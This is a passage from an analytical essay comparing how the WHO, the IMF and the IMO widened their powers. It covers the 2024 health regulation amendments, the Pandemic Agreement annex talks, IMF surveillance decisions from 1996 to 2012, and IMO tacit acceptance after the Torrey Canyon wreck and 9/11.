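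The next large Ebola epidemic, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020, partly tested the reforms. The WHO sent hundreds of staff, many into areas where armed groups were fighting. But the emergency committee advised against a declaration three times, and the WHO did not declare an emergency until July 2019, almost a year into the outbreak. The reforms had improved its field work much more than its willingness to declare emergencies.

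### What COVID-19 exposed

The rule on unofficial reports worked at first. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The next day they asked China to verify it, and they received information on 3 January. The WHO could not check whether the information was complete. Phelan and Gostin blame part of what followed on failures to notify early and accurately in Wuhan, and describe the later amendments as a response to those failures.

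The emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January. On 30 January Tedros, by then Director-General, declared an emergency. Fewer than 100 people outside China were then known to have the disease. Most governments did little in response. On 11 March Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, and newspapers reported this as a formal declaration. The regulations gave him no power to declare a pandemic, but the word got far more attention than the emergency declaration had.

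Governments also ignored the WHO's advice on travel, both at the start of the pandemic and later. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported a new variant, later named Omicron. Within days, dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa. By then, rich countries had bought most of the early vaccines.

Reviewers of the regulations after H1N1 and after the West African Ebola epidemic had mostly told governments to follow the existing rules, not change them. COVID-19 ended that consensus. In 2021, an independent panel concluded that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", as Phelan and Gostin report, and also called for a new treaty.

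### The 2024 amendments

The United States preferred to amend the existing regulations. In January 2022 it proposed changes to 13 articles, according to WHO's *Proposed Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022). That May, the only change members could agree on was a faster timetable for future amendments. These would take effect 12 months after the Director-General's notice instead of 24, and states would have 10 months to object instead of 18. Members also opened the whole text to revision, which led to more than 300 proposals.

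The talks came close to collapse. Members finally adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's Assembly. Its best-known change is a new, higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General may declare one when a communicable disease meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
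- It exceeds, or is at high risk of exceeding, what their health systems can handle.
- It causes, or is at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption.
- It calls for rapid, fair and better coordinated international action, involving all of government and society.

Declaring a pandemic emergency does not allow the Director-General to give orders, and the recommendations that follow are still advice. The new level mainly gives the Director-General an official way to use the word "pandemic", which had caught the world's attention in March 2020.

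Other amendments expand the WHO's tasks. It must now assess the need for vaccines, medicines and tests in an emergency and work to remove barriers to fair access. States must support this work, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". A new mechanism is meant to coordinate funding for poorer countries, which had asked for a new fund but did not get one. Each state must also name a national authority to oversee how it carries out the regulations.

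Enforcement changed least. The United States and the European Union wanted a body that would examine whether states complied, but African countries preferred a gentler committee and largely prevailed. The new committee, made up of all the parties, is "facilitative and consultative in nature only". Phelan and Gostin still consider it progress, since the regulations had never had a mechanism for compliance.

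The amendments deal with finance and vaccine supply, which are only loosely related to the quarantine rules described in Article 21. Phelan and Gostin argue that by adopting them, the members also affirmed a broad reading of the Assembly's power to make regulations. If they are right, the Assembly's lawmaking power grew by reinterpretation while its members were debating other matters. The reading is reasonable, because countries without vaccines are more likely to export a disease, but no court has tested it.

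### Who objected, and why

Tedros sent formal notice of the amendments on 19 September 2024, which gave most states until 19 July 2025 to object. The British government used the ten months to review the changes and accepted all of them, according to a ministerial answer to the UK Parliament. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025.

Eleven states had rejected the amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because their law required parliament or other authorities to approve them first, and these states were expected to withdraw their rejections afterwards. The shorter timetable probably caused some of these rejections. France, Ireland, South Africa and several others accepted the amendments but took an extra year to adjust their laws. Four states that had rejected the 2022 timetable still had the older, longer deadlines,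 which a letter from the WHO (2024) set at 19 March 2026 for objections and 19 September 2026 for entry into force.

Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have rejected the amendments for political reasons. The United States, whose proposals had started the amendment process, announced its rejection in July 2025, as reported in New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. The Trump administration described the amendments as a threat to American sovereignty.

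That claim describes the amendments poorly. They leave the WHO's recommendations non-binding and confirm each state's right to make its own health laws. Critics have a better argument about procedure, since an opt-out rule can bind a country to amendments its parliament never voted on. Some of the new duties also raise concerns. For example, the amendments expect governments to be able to address misinformation during an outbreak, and Switzerland made a reservation on this point to protect free speech.

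The rejections have complicated the system, but it still works. States that rejected the amendments remain bound by the older regulations. If a Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, those states will have the same duties as in an ordinary international emergency, even though they have not accepted the new emergency level.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Members negotiated the Pandemic Agreement alongside the amendments but adopted it as a treaty under Article 19. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and approved the text on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The treaty covers subjects the regulations barely touch, such as preventing diseases from passing from animals to people, sharing technology and spreading vaccine production more widely.

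Under an unusual clause, nothing in the treaty gives the WHO secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. The clause specifically rules out WHO orders to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. The WHO had never had such powers, but governments added the clause to answer claims that the treaty would give it control of national health policy. The clause will also make it hard for a future secretariat to argue that the treaty implies a power over national policy, the kind of broad reading through which other organizations have gained powers.

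The Agreement cannot take effect yet. It needs 60 ratifications, and states cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from studying them. The dispute behind the annex dates from before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing avian influenza samples because companies were using them to develop vaccines it could not afford. Under the treaty, countries would share samples and genetic data quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their production of vaccines, tests and medicines available to the WHO in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

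In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two plans they have been discussing since then. Under the African countries' plan, the country or region where a sample was found keeps control of the sample and the raw data, and companies must accept binding terms before they get access. The European Union's plan would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with different kinds of access for different users. Both plans include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, binding contracts, and permanent identifiers for tracing a sample and the data derived from it.

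Countries disagree mainly about when a company's obligations should begin. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would tie access to benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialized countries reply that such strict terms could slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to go around the system. The last concern is realistic, because anyone can copy a genetic sequence once a laboratory has put it online. Pakistan answers that countries will share quickly and confidently only when they "can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*), which is hard to dispute after COVID-19.

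The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. Its Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress but no agreement, and negotiators planned further rounds for January, February and March, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

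| Instrument | Adopted | How it binds a state | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 regulations | May 2005 | Unless the state objects | In force since June 2007 |
| 2022 amendments (faster timetable) | May 2022 | Unless the state objects | In force since May 2024; four states rejected them |
| 2024 amendments | June 2024 | Unless the state objects | In force since September 2025; eleven states rejected them by the main deadline |
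| Pandemic Agreement | May 2025 | Only if the state ratifies | Not yet open for signature |
| Annex on pathogens and benefits | Not yet | Together with the Agreement | Under negotiation, due in May 2027 |

One cause of the delay is that the annex would commit companies to give up part of their output, which is worth a lot of money in a pandemic. The 2024 amendments mostly avoided such commitments. An opt-out rule would not have made an agreement on the annex easier to reach, only quicker to take effect.

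### More rules, less money

The United States, the WHO's largest donor, has left the organization. The WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the year. President Trump gave notice in 2020, and his successor cancelled it. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the size of American payments. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Constitution of the World Health Organisation* records the notice on 22 January 2025 and the end of membership exactly a year later. The United States left without paying about $260 million in dues. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too.

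A country that leaves the WHO does not automatically leave the regulations. Phelan and Gostin treat the two as separate questions, and states outside the organization can be parties to the regulations. So the United States may still have a legal duty to report an outbreak to the WHO even though it is no longer a member, but an American government might not feel bound by that duty.

The loss of money was more immediate. The United States had given the WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023 combined. In May 2025 members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, down from $6.8 billion for the previous two years and about a fifth less than the secretariat had first proposed. In November 2025 the WHO was still about $1 billion short of the $4.2 billion, and it expected to lose up to 22 percent of its staff, or more than 2,000 jobs.

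WHO members raised their compulsory dues by 20 percent in 2025, after a similar increase in 2023. This is a lasting gain, because the WHO can spend dues as it chooses, while donors usually attach conditions to their gifts. But the increase is too small to replace what the organization has lost. Governments have also put new money for pandemic preparedness elsewhere, notably in a fund they set up at the World Bank in 2022.

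The WHO has to assess vaccine needs, support a new committee and prepare to run a laboratory network with far fewer staff than it had when members agreed to most of those tasks. The opt-out rule can give a secretariat new duties within a year, but it can't make governments pay for them. Despite its strong legal mandate, the WHO had a weak emergency budget in 2014, and it did not declare an emergency over Ebola until more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak.

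## How board decisions widened IMF surveillance

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) needs only a decision by its Executive Board to widen its compulsory examination of members' economies. A member that opposes the decision must still undergo the wider examination, whereas the WHO's opt-out rule lets a state reject a new regulation. The Board has made several such decisions since the 1990s, mostly after financial crises.

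### What members owe the Fund

Surveillance is the IMF's monitoring of the world economy and of each member's policies. Its legal basis is Article IV of the Fund's treaty, the Articles of Agreement. Article IV covers members' exchange-rate policies and the working of the international monetary system. It has not changed since the 1978 amendment, according to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office.

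Most members have a consultation every year. Fund economists visit, question the finance ministry and central bank, and write a report with advice, which the Board discusses. The member must take part but need not follow the advice. If the member is borrowing from the IMF, however, the loan is usually paid out in instalments, and the IMF can withhold the next one if the government has not carried out the agreed policies.

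The Board has 25 directors. A few of the largest members have their own director, and the others share one with a group of countries. Votes depend mainly on quotas, the sums that members pay in, which roughly reflect the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes. It cannot block ordinary decisions alone, because they need only a majority of the votes cast. But it can block an amendment to the treaty, which needs the approval of three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of all votes. The Board usually seeks consensus instead of counting votes, though directors know how a vote would turn out.

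The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office explains that the Articles left the Board a lot of room to interpret the Fund's tasks because the founders could not foresee how the postwar economy would develop. When the Fund's managers wanted to examine something new, they could therefore rely on the Board's interpretation, which was easier than amending the Articles.

| Year | Change | Who had to accept it |
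|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | Standards for publishing economic data | Countries that chose to subscribe |
| 1999 | Financial sector assessments, and reports on standards and codes | Countries that volunteered |
| 2007 | New principles for judging exchange-rate and other policies | Every member |
| 2010 | Compulsory financial stability assessments | 25 financial centres, later 47 |
| 2012 | Discussion of how any policy affects other countries | Every member |

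### Voluntary checks after Mexico and Asia

Mexico nearly ran out of dollars in December 1994. Investors had not realized how quickly its reserves were falling, partly because the government published the figures only three times a year. In 1996 the IMF set up a data standard for countries that borrow on international markets. Subscribers promise to publish specified statistics on a fixed schedule. The IMF added a looser standard for other countries in 1997.

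In July 1997, Thailand stopped defending its currency, and the crisis soon spread to Indonesia and South Korea. Thailand's central bank had already committed most of its foreign currency in contracts that its published reserve figures did not show. In 1999, the IMF's Executive Board tightened the Fund's data standard to require subscribing countries to disclose such commitments.

Better data would not have been enough, because the Fund already knew that Thailand was in danger. The IMF's official history describes more than two years of increasingly strong and "ultimately desperate" warnings to the Thai authorities.

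The Asian crisis also exposed how little the IMF knew about banks, whose soundness it had not regularly examined before the 1990s. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program. Under the program, specialists estimate how a country's banks would cope with a recession or a fall in house prices, and review how well the authorities supervise banks and prepare for failures. The two organizations also began issuing reports on standards and codes, which compare a country's practices with international standards on subjects such as budgets, accounting and banking supervision.

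Governments could refuse both kinds of review. The financial assessments legally counted as technical assistance, like the help ICAO offered in its first safety programme. The United States declined a financial assessment for years.

### The amendment that the Asian crisis helped to kill

The IMF's leaders were also seeking a much larger power, jurisdiction over members' restrictions on capital movements such as cross-border loans and share purchases. The Articles of Agreement let members control these flows. Michel Camdessus, the managing director, wanted to amend the Articles to give the Fund this jurisdiction and make freeing capital flows one of its purposes.

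Fischer (1997), the Fund's second-in-command, argued for the amendment in Hong Kong on 19 September, just before the annual meeting, in *Capital Account Liberalization and the Role of the IMF*. He said it had seemed likely for months that the Board would be told at the meeting to finish the amendment. The committee of ministers that guides the Fund gave that instruction two days later, in a statement that began, "It is time to add a new chapter to the Bretton Woods agreement" (reproduced in the IMF's *Liberalization of Capital Movements under an Amendment of the Articles*, 1997).

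Over the next few months, foreign lenders pulled their money out of Indonesia and South Korea. Critics argued that these countries had opened up to foreign capital before their banks could handle it. In Washington, leading House Democrats opposed the amendment while the administration needed Congress to approve more money for the Fund. Holder notes that the ministers' committee reaffirmed the plan in April 1998 but did not mention it in October. The Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform* called the proposal controversial and reported that members had not agreed on a text, and they never did agree on one.

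The same crisis strengthened the case for extending the mandate to include examining banks, but it stopped the amendment by making free movement of capital look dangerous. The voting rules also made the amendment harder to pass, but they can't be the main reason it failed, because its supporters lost the argument before anyone voted. In 2012 the Board adopted a more cautious policy that accepts capital controls in some circumstances.

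### The quarrel over exchange rates

In the mid-2000s the United States imported far more than it exported, and China ran a large surplus. American officials accused China of holding down the value of its currency and wanted the IMF to respond more firmly. In 2006 the IMF's managing director, Rodrigo de Rato, convened talks on these imbalances among China, the euro area, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and pressed members to revise the rules for surveillance.

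Amending Article IV was not practical, so in June 2007 the Board replaced its 1977 decision on surveillance. Under a new principle, a member "should avoid exchange rate policies that result in external instability". Governments could now face criticism for the effects of a policy, whatever its purpose. The decision also made financial policy a core subject of the consultations, alongside exchange-rate, monetary and budget policy.

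The Fund's internal guidance then required staff to formally judge whether a currency was fundamentally misaligned. China resisted, and its consultations stopped for three years, according to Bossone (2024), in *The IMF's Integrated Surveillance Decision*. The Fund also delayed consultations with countries in a similar position. Consultations resumed only in 2009, after Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the next managing director, dropped the requirement.

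A Board majority gave the United States the rule it wanted, but the Fund could not apply it to China, a large member that refused to cooperate and did not need a loan. OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026), a critical commentary from a think tank for central banks and public investors, argues that the Fund kept rewriting its principles instead of doing its job. That seems a fair description of the result, though it gives too little weight to China's refusal. The United States later persuaded the Fund to publish a regular External Sector Report on imbalances and exchange rates.

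### Why the IMF missed the 2008 crash

While staff and governments argued about currencies, banks in the United States and Europe were building up the risks that led to the global financial crisis. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues (2011) examined the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007 for its evaluation office and found few clear warnings. In its main forecast of April 2007, the Fund predicted that "world growth will continue to be strong". It praised light regulation in the United States and encouraged Germany and Canada to make their more cautious banks more innovative and profitable. Iceland's banking sector grew from about 100 percent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent, yet IMF staff called Iceland's prospects "enviable" in their 2007 report.

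Some people inside the Fund saw the danger. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. His warnings did not change the Fund's work programme or its main reports.

Lamdany and colleagues blame the failure on groupthink among the Fund's economists, departments that did not share information, and too much deference to the central banks of rich countries. Some senior staff thought that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Others doubted that managers would back them against a large shareholder. One staff member explained the reluctance to criticize such governments by saying "you're owned by" them. The evaluators did not think political pressure was a major cause, except possibly in the form of this self-censorship.

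A lack of legal power was not the main reason the IMF failed to warn of the 2008 financial crisis. The United States did refuse repeated requests for a financial assessment between 2004 and 2007, and one might have helped. But the IMF updated its assessments of Britain and Ireland in 2006, and its conclusions were reassuring.

The Fund did better in emerging markets, where staff expected trouble. It regularly checked these countries for weaknesses, and the September 2007 data showed medium or high vulnerability in every country that later asked for an IMF programme. The exercise excluded rich countries, although some senior staff and directors had suggested adding them in 2003 and 2004. In 2009, staff applied a new version for rich countries to data from 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks. Staff designed that version with hindsight, but the result still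 suggests that the Fund could have noticed more with the information it had.

### Compulsory assessments for financial centres

In September 2010 the Board made financial stability assessments compulsory for members whose financial sectors were large or connected enough to endanger others. The IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/135* (2010) shows that the Board did this without an amendment by moving the stability part of the voluntary programme into the Article IV consultations, which members already had a duty to hold. Assessments were required at least every five years, although a number of directors wanted them every three. Reviews of compliance with standards and codes stayed voluntary.

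The managing director drew up the list of members using criteria that most directors accepted. It included 25 members, among them the United States, China, Britain and Luxembourg, and covered almost 90 percent of the global financial system, according to Reuters' *IMF to conduct mandatory financial sector check-ups* (2010).

The crisis mattered here chiefly because it changed the American position. In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the G20 governments promised to undergo assessments. The Fund completed its first assessment of the United States in July 2010. The Board's decision two months later turned the G20's emergency promise into a lasting obligation and extended it to financial centres outside the G20.

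Within a few years, 24 of the 25 had been assessed or were about to be, according to *IMF Broadens Financial Surveillance*. The Board then revised its criteria to give more weight to connections between countries, and the list grew to 29 in 2013, according to the IMF's *2021 FSAP Review*. In 2021 the Board extended the requirement to 47 places, with assessments every five years for 32 of them and every ten years for the other 15.

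A member that refused an assessment would break its duty to consult, but the Fund's first penalty for such a breach is to cut off access to its loans, which matters little to a country that does not expect to borrow. The assessors' advice is not binding either. Governments also chose a new body, the Financial Stability Board, rather than the IMF to coordinate financial regulation.

Member governments were more generous with money for lending. Before the crisis the Fund had so few borrowers that it was shrinking, and nearly 500 staff left between May 2008 and May 2009. By 2013 its resources had roughly quadrupled to about $1 trillion, according to the evaluation office. Much of this came from loans by member governments, because the doubling of quotas they agreed to in 2010 did not take effect until 2016. A further quota increase still needs approval from the United States, which had not ratified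 it by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the Fund.

### The 2012 decision on cross-border effects

The crash had also shown that one country's policies could severely damage another's economy, an effect known as a spillover. An IMF paper, *Modernizing the Legal Framework for Surveillance* (2012), said that the existing rules had an "exchange rate bias" and hampered discussion of spillovers. Bossone reports that the Fund's managers considered asking for stronger obligations on members but found that governments did not want them. Rich countries wanted to keep their freedom to make policy, and poorer ones distrusted an organization in which rich countries held so many votes.

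The Integrated Surveillance Decision of July 2012 was a compromise that let IMF staff discuss more of a policy's effects on other countries without obliging governments to follow their suggestions. Suppose a large country cuts interest rates to revive its economy, and investors looking for higher returns move money into a smaller country, where property prices and debts rise sharply. Under the 2007 decision, staff could raise this in the large country's consultation only if the policy also threatened that country's own external stability. Since 2012 they have been able to raise it whenever it might seriously disturb the international monetary system, and to suggest another policy. The large country can refuse, as long as it is promoting its own stability.

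The decision also opened the consultations to almost any subject. They must cover exchange-rate, monetary, budget and financial policy, and can cover anything else that may significantly affect a country's domestic stability or its payments to and from the rest of the world, a test the Fund calls macrocriticality. A 2014 review, quoted in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), warned that this single test "could imply a massive expansion of the Fund's advice". Between 2018 and 2022 the Board approved strategies on corruption and governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender.

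The Fund's budget, adjusted for inflation, was almost the same in 2023 as in 2003, so staff covered many of these subjects thinly. Most directors told the evaluators that the managing director and a few member countries with large voting shares had largely driven the choice of subjects. The theory that officials expand their own organizations fits this growth better than it fits most of the Fund's history, since no single crisis required the growth.

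Surveillance that was widened by Board decision may also be easier to narrow. In April 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, again called on the Fund to stop its work on climate, international development and "social issues", the Bretton Woods Project reports. No treaty text protects that work, and the Board could drop it by the same kind of decision that added it. The Fund scheduled a new review of its surveillance to finish before its October 2026 meetings, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026).

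### Did wider surveillance change policy?

For years the Fund's reviews focused mostly on the quality of its reports. In its 2021 review, the Fund also tried to measure "traction", meaning whether governments engage with its advice and act on it. Staff surveyed officials, used software to score governments' responses in consultation reports, and tracked whether governments had carried out earlier recommendations.

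According to Bossone's summary of the results, rich and poorer countries took up advice at broadly similar rates, but rich countries were less receptive to it. Advice had less influence in large, financially open economies, especially when it concerned how their policies affected other countries, the main subject the Board had added to surveillance in 2012.

The surveys in the IMF's *2021 CSR* (2021) found more influence on budget, structural and financial policy than on monetary policy and external matters such as exchange rates. So the Fund seems to have had more effect on financial policy, which it took up seriously only in the late 1990s, than on exchange rates, the subject Article IV was written for. But none of these measures can show that a government acted because of the advice, since a finance minister may welcome a recommendation to do something the ministry had already planned.

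The content of the Fund's advice has improved. In 2007 the Fund thought American banks were sound and praised financial innovation. In its 2026 consultation with the United States, it recommended stronger oversight of risks from lending outside the banks and from high asset prices (IMF 2026). The Fund has also become more candid about China. Its staff estimated in 2026 that China's currency was undervalued by 12 to 21 percent, the kind of judgment that had helped to stop consultations in 2007. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, complains that such findings rarely get the recognition they deserve.

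### Why large creditors can ignore the advice

Thailand shows how much more influence the Fund has over a country that needs a loan. Thailand resisted the Fund's warnings until July 1997. In August it needed about $4 billion from the IMF, and it agreed to raise its sales tax from 7 to 10 percent and to restructure its finance companies, most of which it closed by the end of the year. The Fund's surveillance powers over Thailand did not change between July and August. Its leverage came from the money it could withhold, as de Larosière's had with Mexico's creditor banks in 1982.

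China does not need to borrow from the IMF because it holds very large reserves of foreign currency. The United States is the world's largest debtor, but it borrows in dollars, which it issues, so it is also very unlikely to need the IMF's loans. Both countries have large votes on the Board that oversees the staff who assess them. A smaller country that never borrows from the IMF may still worry that a critical report will scare off investors, but this threat is weaker for a government whose bonds investors buy during a panic.

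Between 2004 and 2007 the Fund repeatedly told the United States to reduce its budget deficit. It gave the same advice in 2026, when it expected the deficit to stay between 7 and 8 percent of national output in the coming years. Reuters reporter David Lawder noted that this was more than twice what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was aiming for.

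## How shipping rules grow by tacit acceptance

The IMF's Board could widen surveillance by vote because members already had a duty to consult the Fund. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had no such duty to build on when it began work in 1959. It grew through shipping treaties, which it drafts and keeps up to date. Since the 1970s, governments have amended most of these treaties by tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as agreement.

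### A body that shipping states distrusted

The IMO's founding treaty needed ratification by 21 states, including seven with at least a million tons of shipping each, and did not meet that requirement until March 1958. Many governments attached conditions when they joined. According to IMO, several declared in identical words that they might consider leaving if the organization took up "matters of a purely commercial or economic nature". By the time its Assembly first met, members had filed so many reservations that the organization had to keep to technical subjects, mainly safety.

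The new organization could draft treaties and call conferences of governments to adopt them. It also took responsibility for a treaty against oil pollution, which a London conference had adopted in 1954 and agreed to place in its care.

### The Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon, carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The oil fouled beaches in Cornwall and later in Brittany. The ship flew the Liberian flag and lay outside British territorial waters, which then extended three miles. Normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it there, so it was unclear what Britain could lawfully do. After salvors failed to refloat the ship, the British government sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the remaining oil.

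It was also unclear who would pay. American law let the owner, a Bermuda company, try to limit its liability to the value of what was left of the ship, one lifeboat worth $50. Britain gained leverage by having a sister ship arrested in Singapore, and in 1969 the owner settled with Britain and France for £3 million. Britain could not have used this tactic against a company with only one ship.

The IMO set up a Legal Committee to work on these questions and a sub-committee for the environment. Within 32 months of the wreck, governments had adopted two treaties. The first lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas after an accident that poses a grave risk of oil pollution. The second makes the shipowner liable for oil damage up to a limit, without proof of fault, and requires insurance. Under a 1971 treaty, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea must pay into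 a fund that covers damage above the owner's limit.

The 1973 convention known as MARPOL covers accidents and also limits what ships may discharge in normal operation, including oil, chemicals, sewage and garbage. To take effect, it needed ratification by 15 states that together had half the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it. After a series of tanker accidents near the United States that winter, governments adopted a protocol in 1978 that absorbed the convention and gave states more time to apply the rules on chemicals.

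| Instrument | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on intervention at sea | November 1969 | May 1975 | Over 5 years |
| Convention on liability for oil damage | November 1969 | June 1975 | Over 5 years |
| Compensation fund convention | December 1971 | October 1978 | Almost 7 years |
| MARPOL, with its 1978 protocol | November 1973 | October 1983 | Almost 10 years |
| Ship and port security code | December 2002 | July 2004 | Under 19 months |

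The wreck led governments to write new law quickly, but they were slow to ratify it. The IMO's founding treaty changed even more slowly. In 1975 the Assembly voted to add marine pollution to the organization's purposes and to give a permanent Marine Environment Protection Committee the same rank as its safety committee. In 1977 it voted to delete the article that limited the organization to consultation and advice. These changes took effect in 1982 and 1984. By then the IMO had been responsible for a pollution treaty for more than 20 years, so the changes codified work it was already doing.

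### How silence becomes consent

Under the older method, called express or explicit acceptance, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. This became harder as a treaty gained parties. If a treaty takes effect with 15 parties and later has 90, an amendment needs 60 acceptances, four times as many as the treaty itself did. Most governments did not object to the amendments but had no urgent reason to process them. IMO's *Conventions* reports that six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, were adopted between 1966 and 1973, and that none received enough acceptances to take effect.

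Under the treaties of the early 1970s, a government's silence began to count as acceptance of a change rather than refusal. Under the 1974 version of SOLAS, governments normally have two years to object to a change in most of the technical rules, and the safety committee can shorten this to one year. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage do. The second test protects the states that register most of the ships. Changes to the main articles of these treaties still need express acceptance.

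MARPOL works in a similar way. Its Annex VI, which covers air pollution, had 108 parties until late 2026. IMO sets out the steps for amending it:

1. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment. Abstentions do not count.
2. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's tonnage.
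3. If neither happens, the amendment enters into force six months later for every party that did not object.

Suppose 90 of the 108 parties vote, 60 in favour and 30 against. This is exactly two-thirds, so the amendment passes. A third of 108 is 36, so the outcome then depends on who objects:

| Who objects | Number of parties | Share of world tonnage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the states that voted no | 30 | 20% | In force for the other 78 |
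| The same states and six that abstained | 36 | 25% | Blocked for everyone |
| Only five states with very large fleets | 5 | 52% | Blocked for everyone |

Under express acceptance, the same amendment would need written acceptances from 72 parties. Even if all 60 supporters sent one, it would fall 12 short. The 18 states that did not vote would then decide the outcome, and their inaction would block the amendment, whereas under tacit acceptance it lets the amendment through.

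The veto in the last row of the table is more plausible than it looks. The registries of Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Singapore and Hong Kong hold 58 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). MARPOL counts gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's size, so the exact share differs. A veto would need agreement among flag states that compete for shipowners' business, and China would have to object for Hong Kong. Some proposals are still at risk. Governments have approved a plan to give coastal states free tracking data on ships within 1,000 nautical miles, and the Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* warns that reservations could keep the plan from meeting the tonnage test.

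Most amendments meet no such resistance. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records that in a 2005 case, no party objected and the change took effect on the planned date. The IMO says amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Shipowners benefit because they know from the day of adoption when they will have to comply.

A state that objects to a MARPOL amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, but parties must not treat the ships of non-parties more favourably than their own. The objector's ships can therefore still face the new rule whenever they enter the ports of states that accepted it.

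### The security code after 9/11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised fears that terrorists might use a ship as a weapon or hide a weapon in a container. In November 2001 the IMO's Assembly called for a review of security measures, and the United States proposed many of the new rules. A conference of SOLAS parties adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code in December 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2004.

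The code requires ships on international voyages, apart from the smallest cargo ships, to have a security plan, a trained security officer and a certificate from the flag state. Governments must also assess their ports and approve a security plan for each port facility. SOLAS had dealt mainly with ships, so the port requirements extended the organization's rules onto land.

Governments adopted the code as an amendment to SOLAS, which already bound nearly all of the world's merchant fleet. The amendment needed no new ratifications, and no state could stop it by delaying. A separate security treaty might have taken as long as MARPOL did to enter into force. Aviation moved at a similar pace after the same attacks, but ICAO's members agreed to compulsory security audits, while the IMO's members relied on each other's port inspectors.

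The IMO cannot enforce its treaties. The flag state has the main responsibility, but some flag states do little checking, and shipowners can choose a lenient one. Port-state control partly solves this problem by letting officials board foreign ships in their ports. If they have "clear grounds" to think a ship's condition does not match its safety certificate, they must keep it from sailing until it is safe. Detention costs the shipowner money every day, regardless of the flag state's view of the rules.

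Port inspections can also change how a registry behaves. Panama found that ships more than 15 years old accounted for over 70 percent of detentions from 2023 to mid-2025, and in August 2025 announced it would stop accepting tankers and bulk carriers of that age, as Lloyd's List's *Top 10 flag states 2025* reports. US pressure over tankers evading sanctions was probably another reason.

American entry rules put more pressure on ships and ports to comply with the security code. Congress had passed a port security law in November 2002, before the IMO conference met. From July 2004 the US Coast Guard could detain or turn away ships that did not comply with the code, and it could impose extra conditions on ships that had recently called at poorly protected foreign ports. A port that ignored the code therefore risked losing ships bound for the United States. Two months before the deadline, only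 a small share of the world's port facilities had an approved plan, but most had one by the end of that summer.

American power and the tacit acceptance procedure both contributed to the code's rapid adoption. Without the IMO, the United States could still have imposed rules on ships visiting its ports, as it had on foreign airlines in the 1990s, so other governments had reason to prefer a common code that they had helped to write. But rapid adoption is weak evidence of how well the code works, since a port can have an approved security plan and still have badly guarded gates.

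### From voluntary to compulsory audits

Port inspectors check ships, but the IMO had no power to check the governments that certify them until February 1997, when amendments to a treaty on seafarers' training took effect. The amendments let the IMO vet how each party trains, examines and certifies its crews. For other subjects, it had only a self-assessment form for governments. Slides from TRACECA, a transport programme linking Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, list the faults of that system: governments chose whether to submit the form, nobody verified the answers, and the results stayed confidential unless the state agreed to release them.

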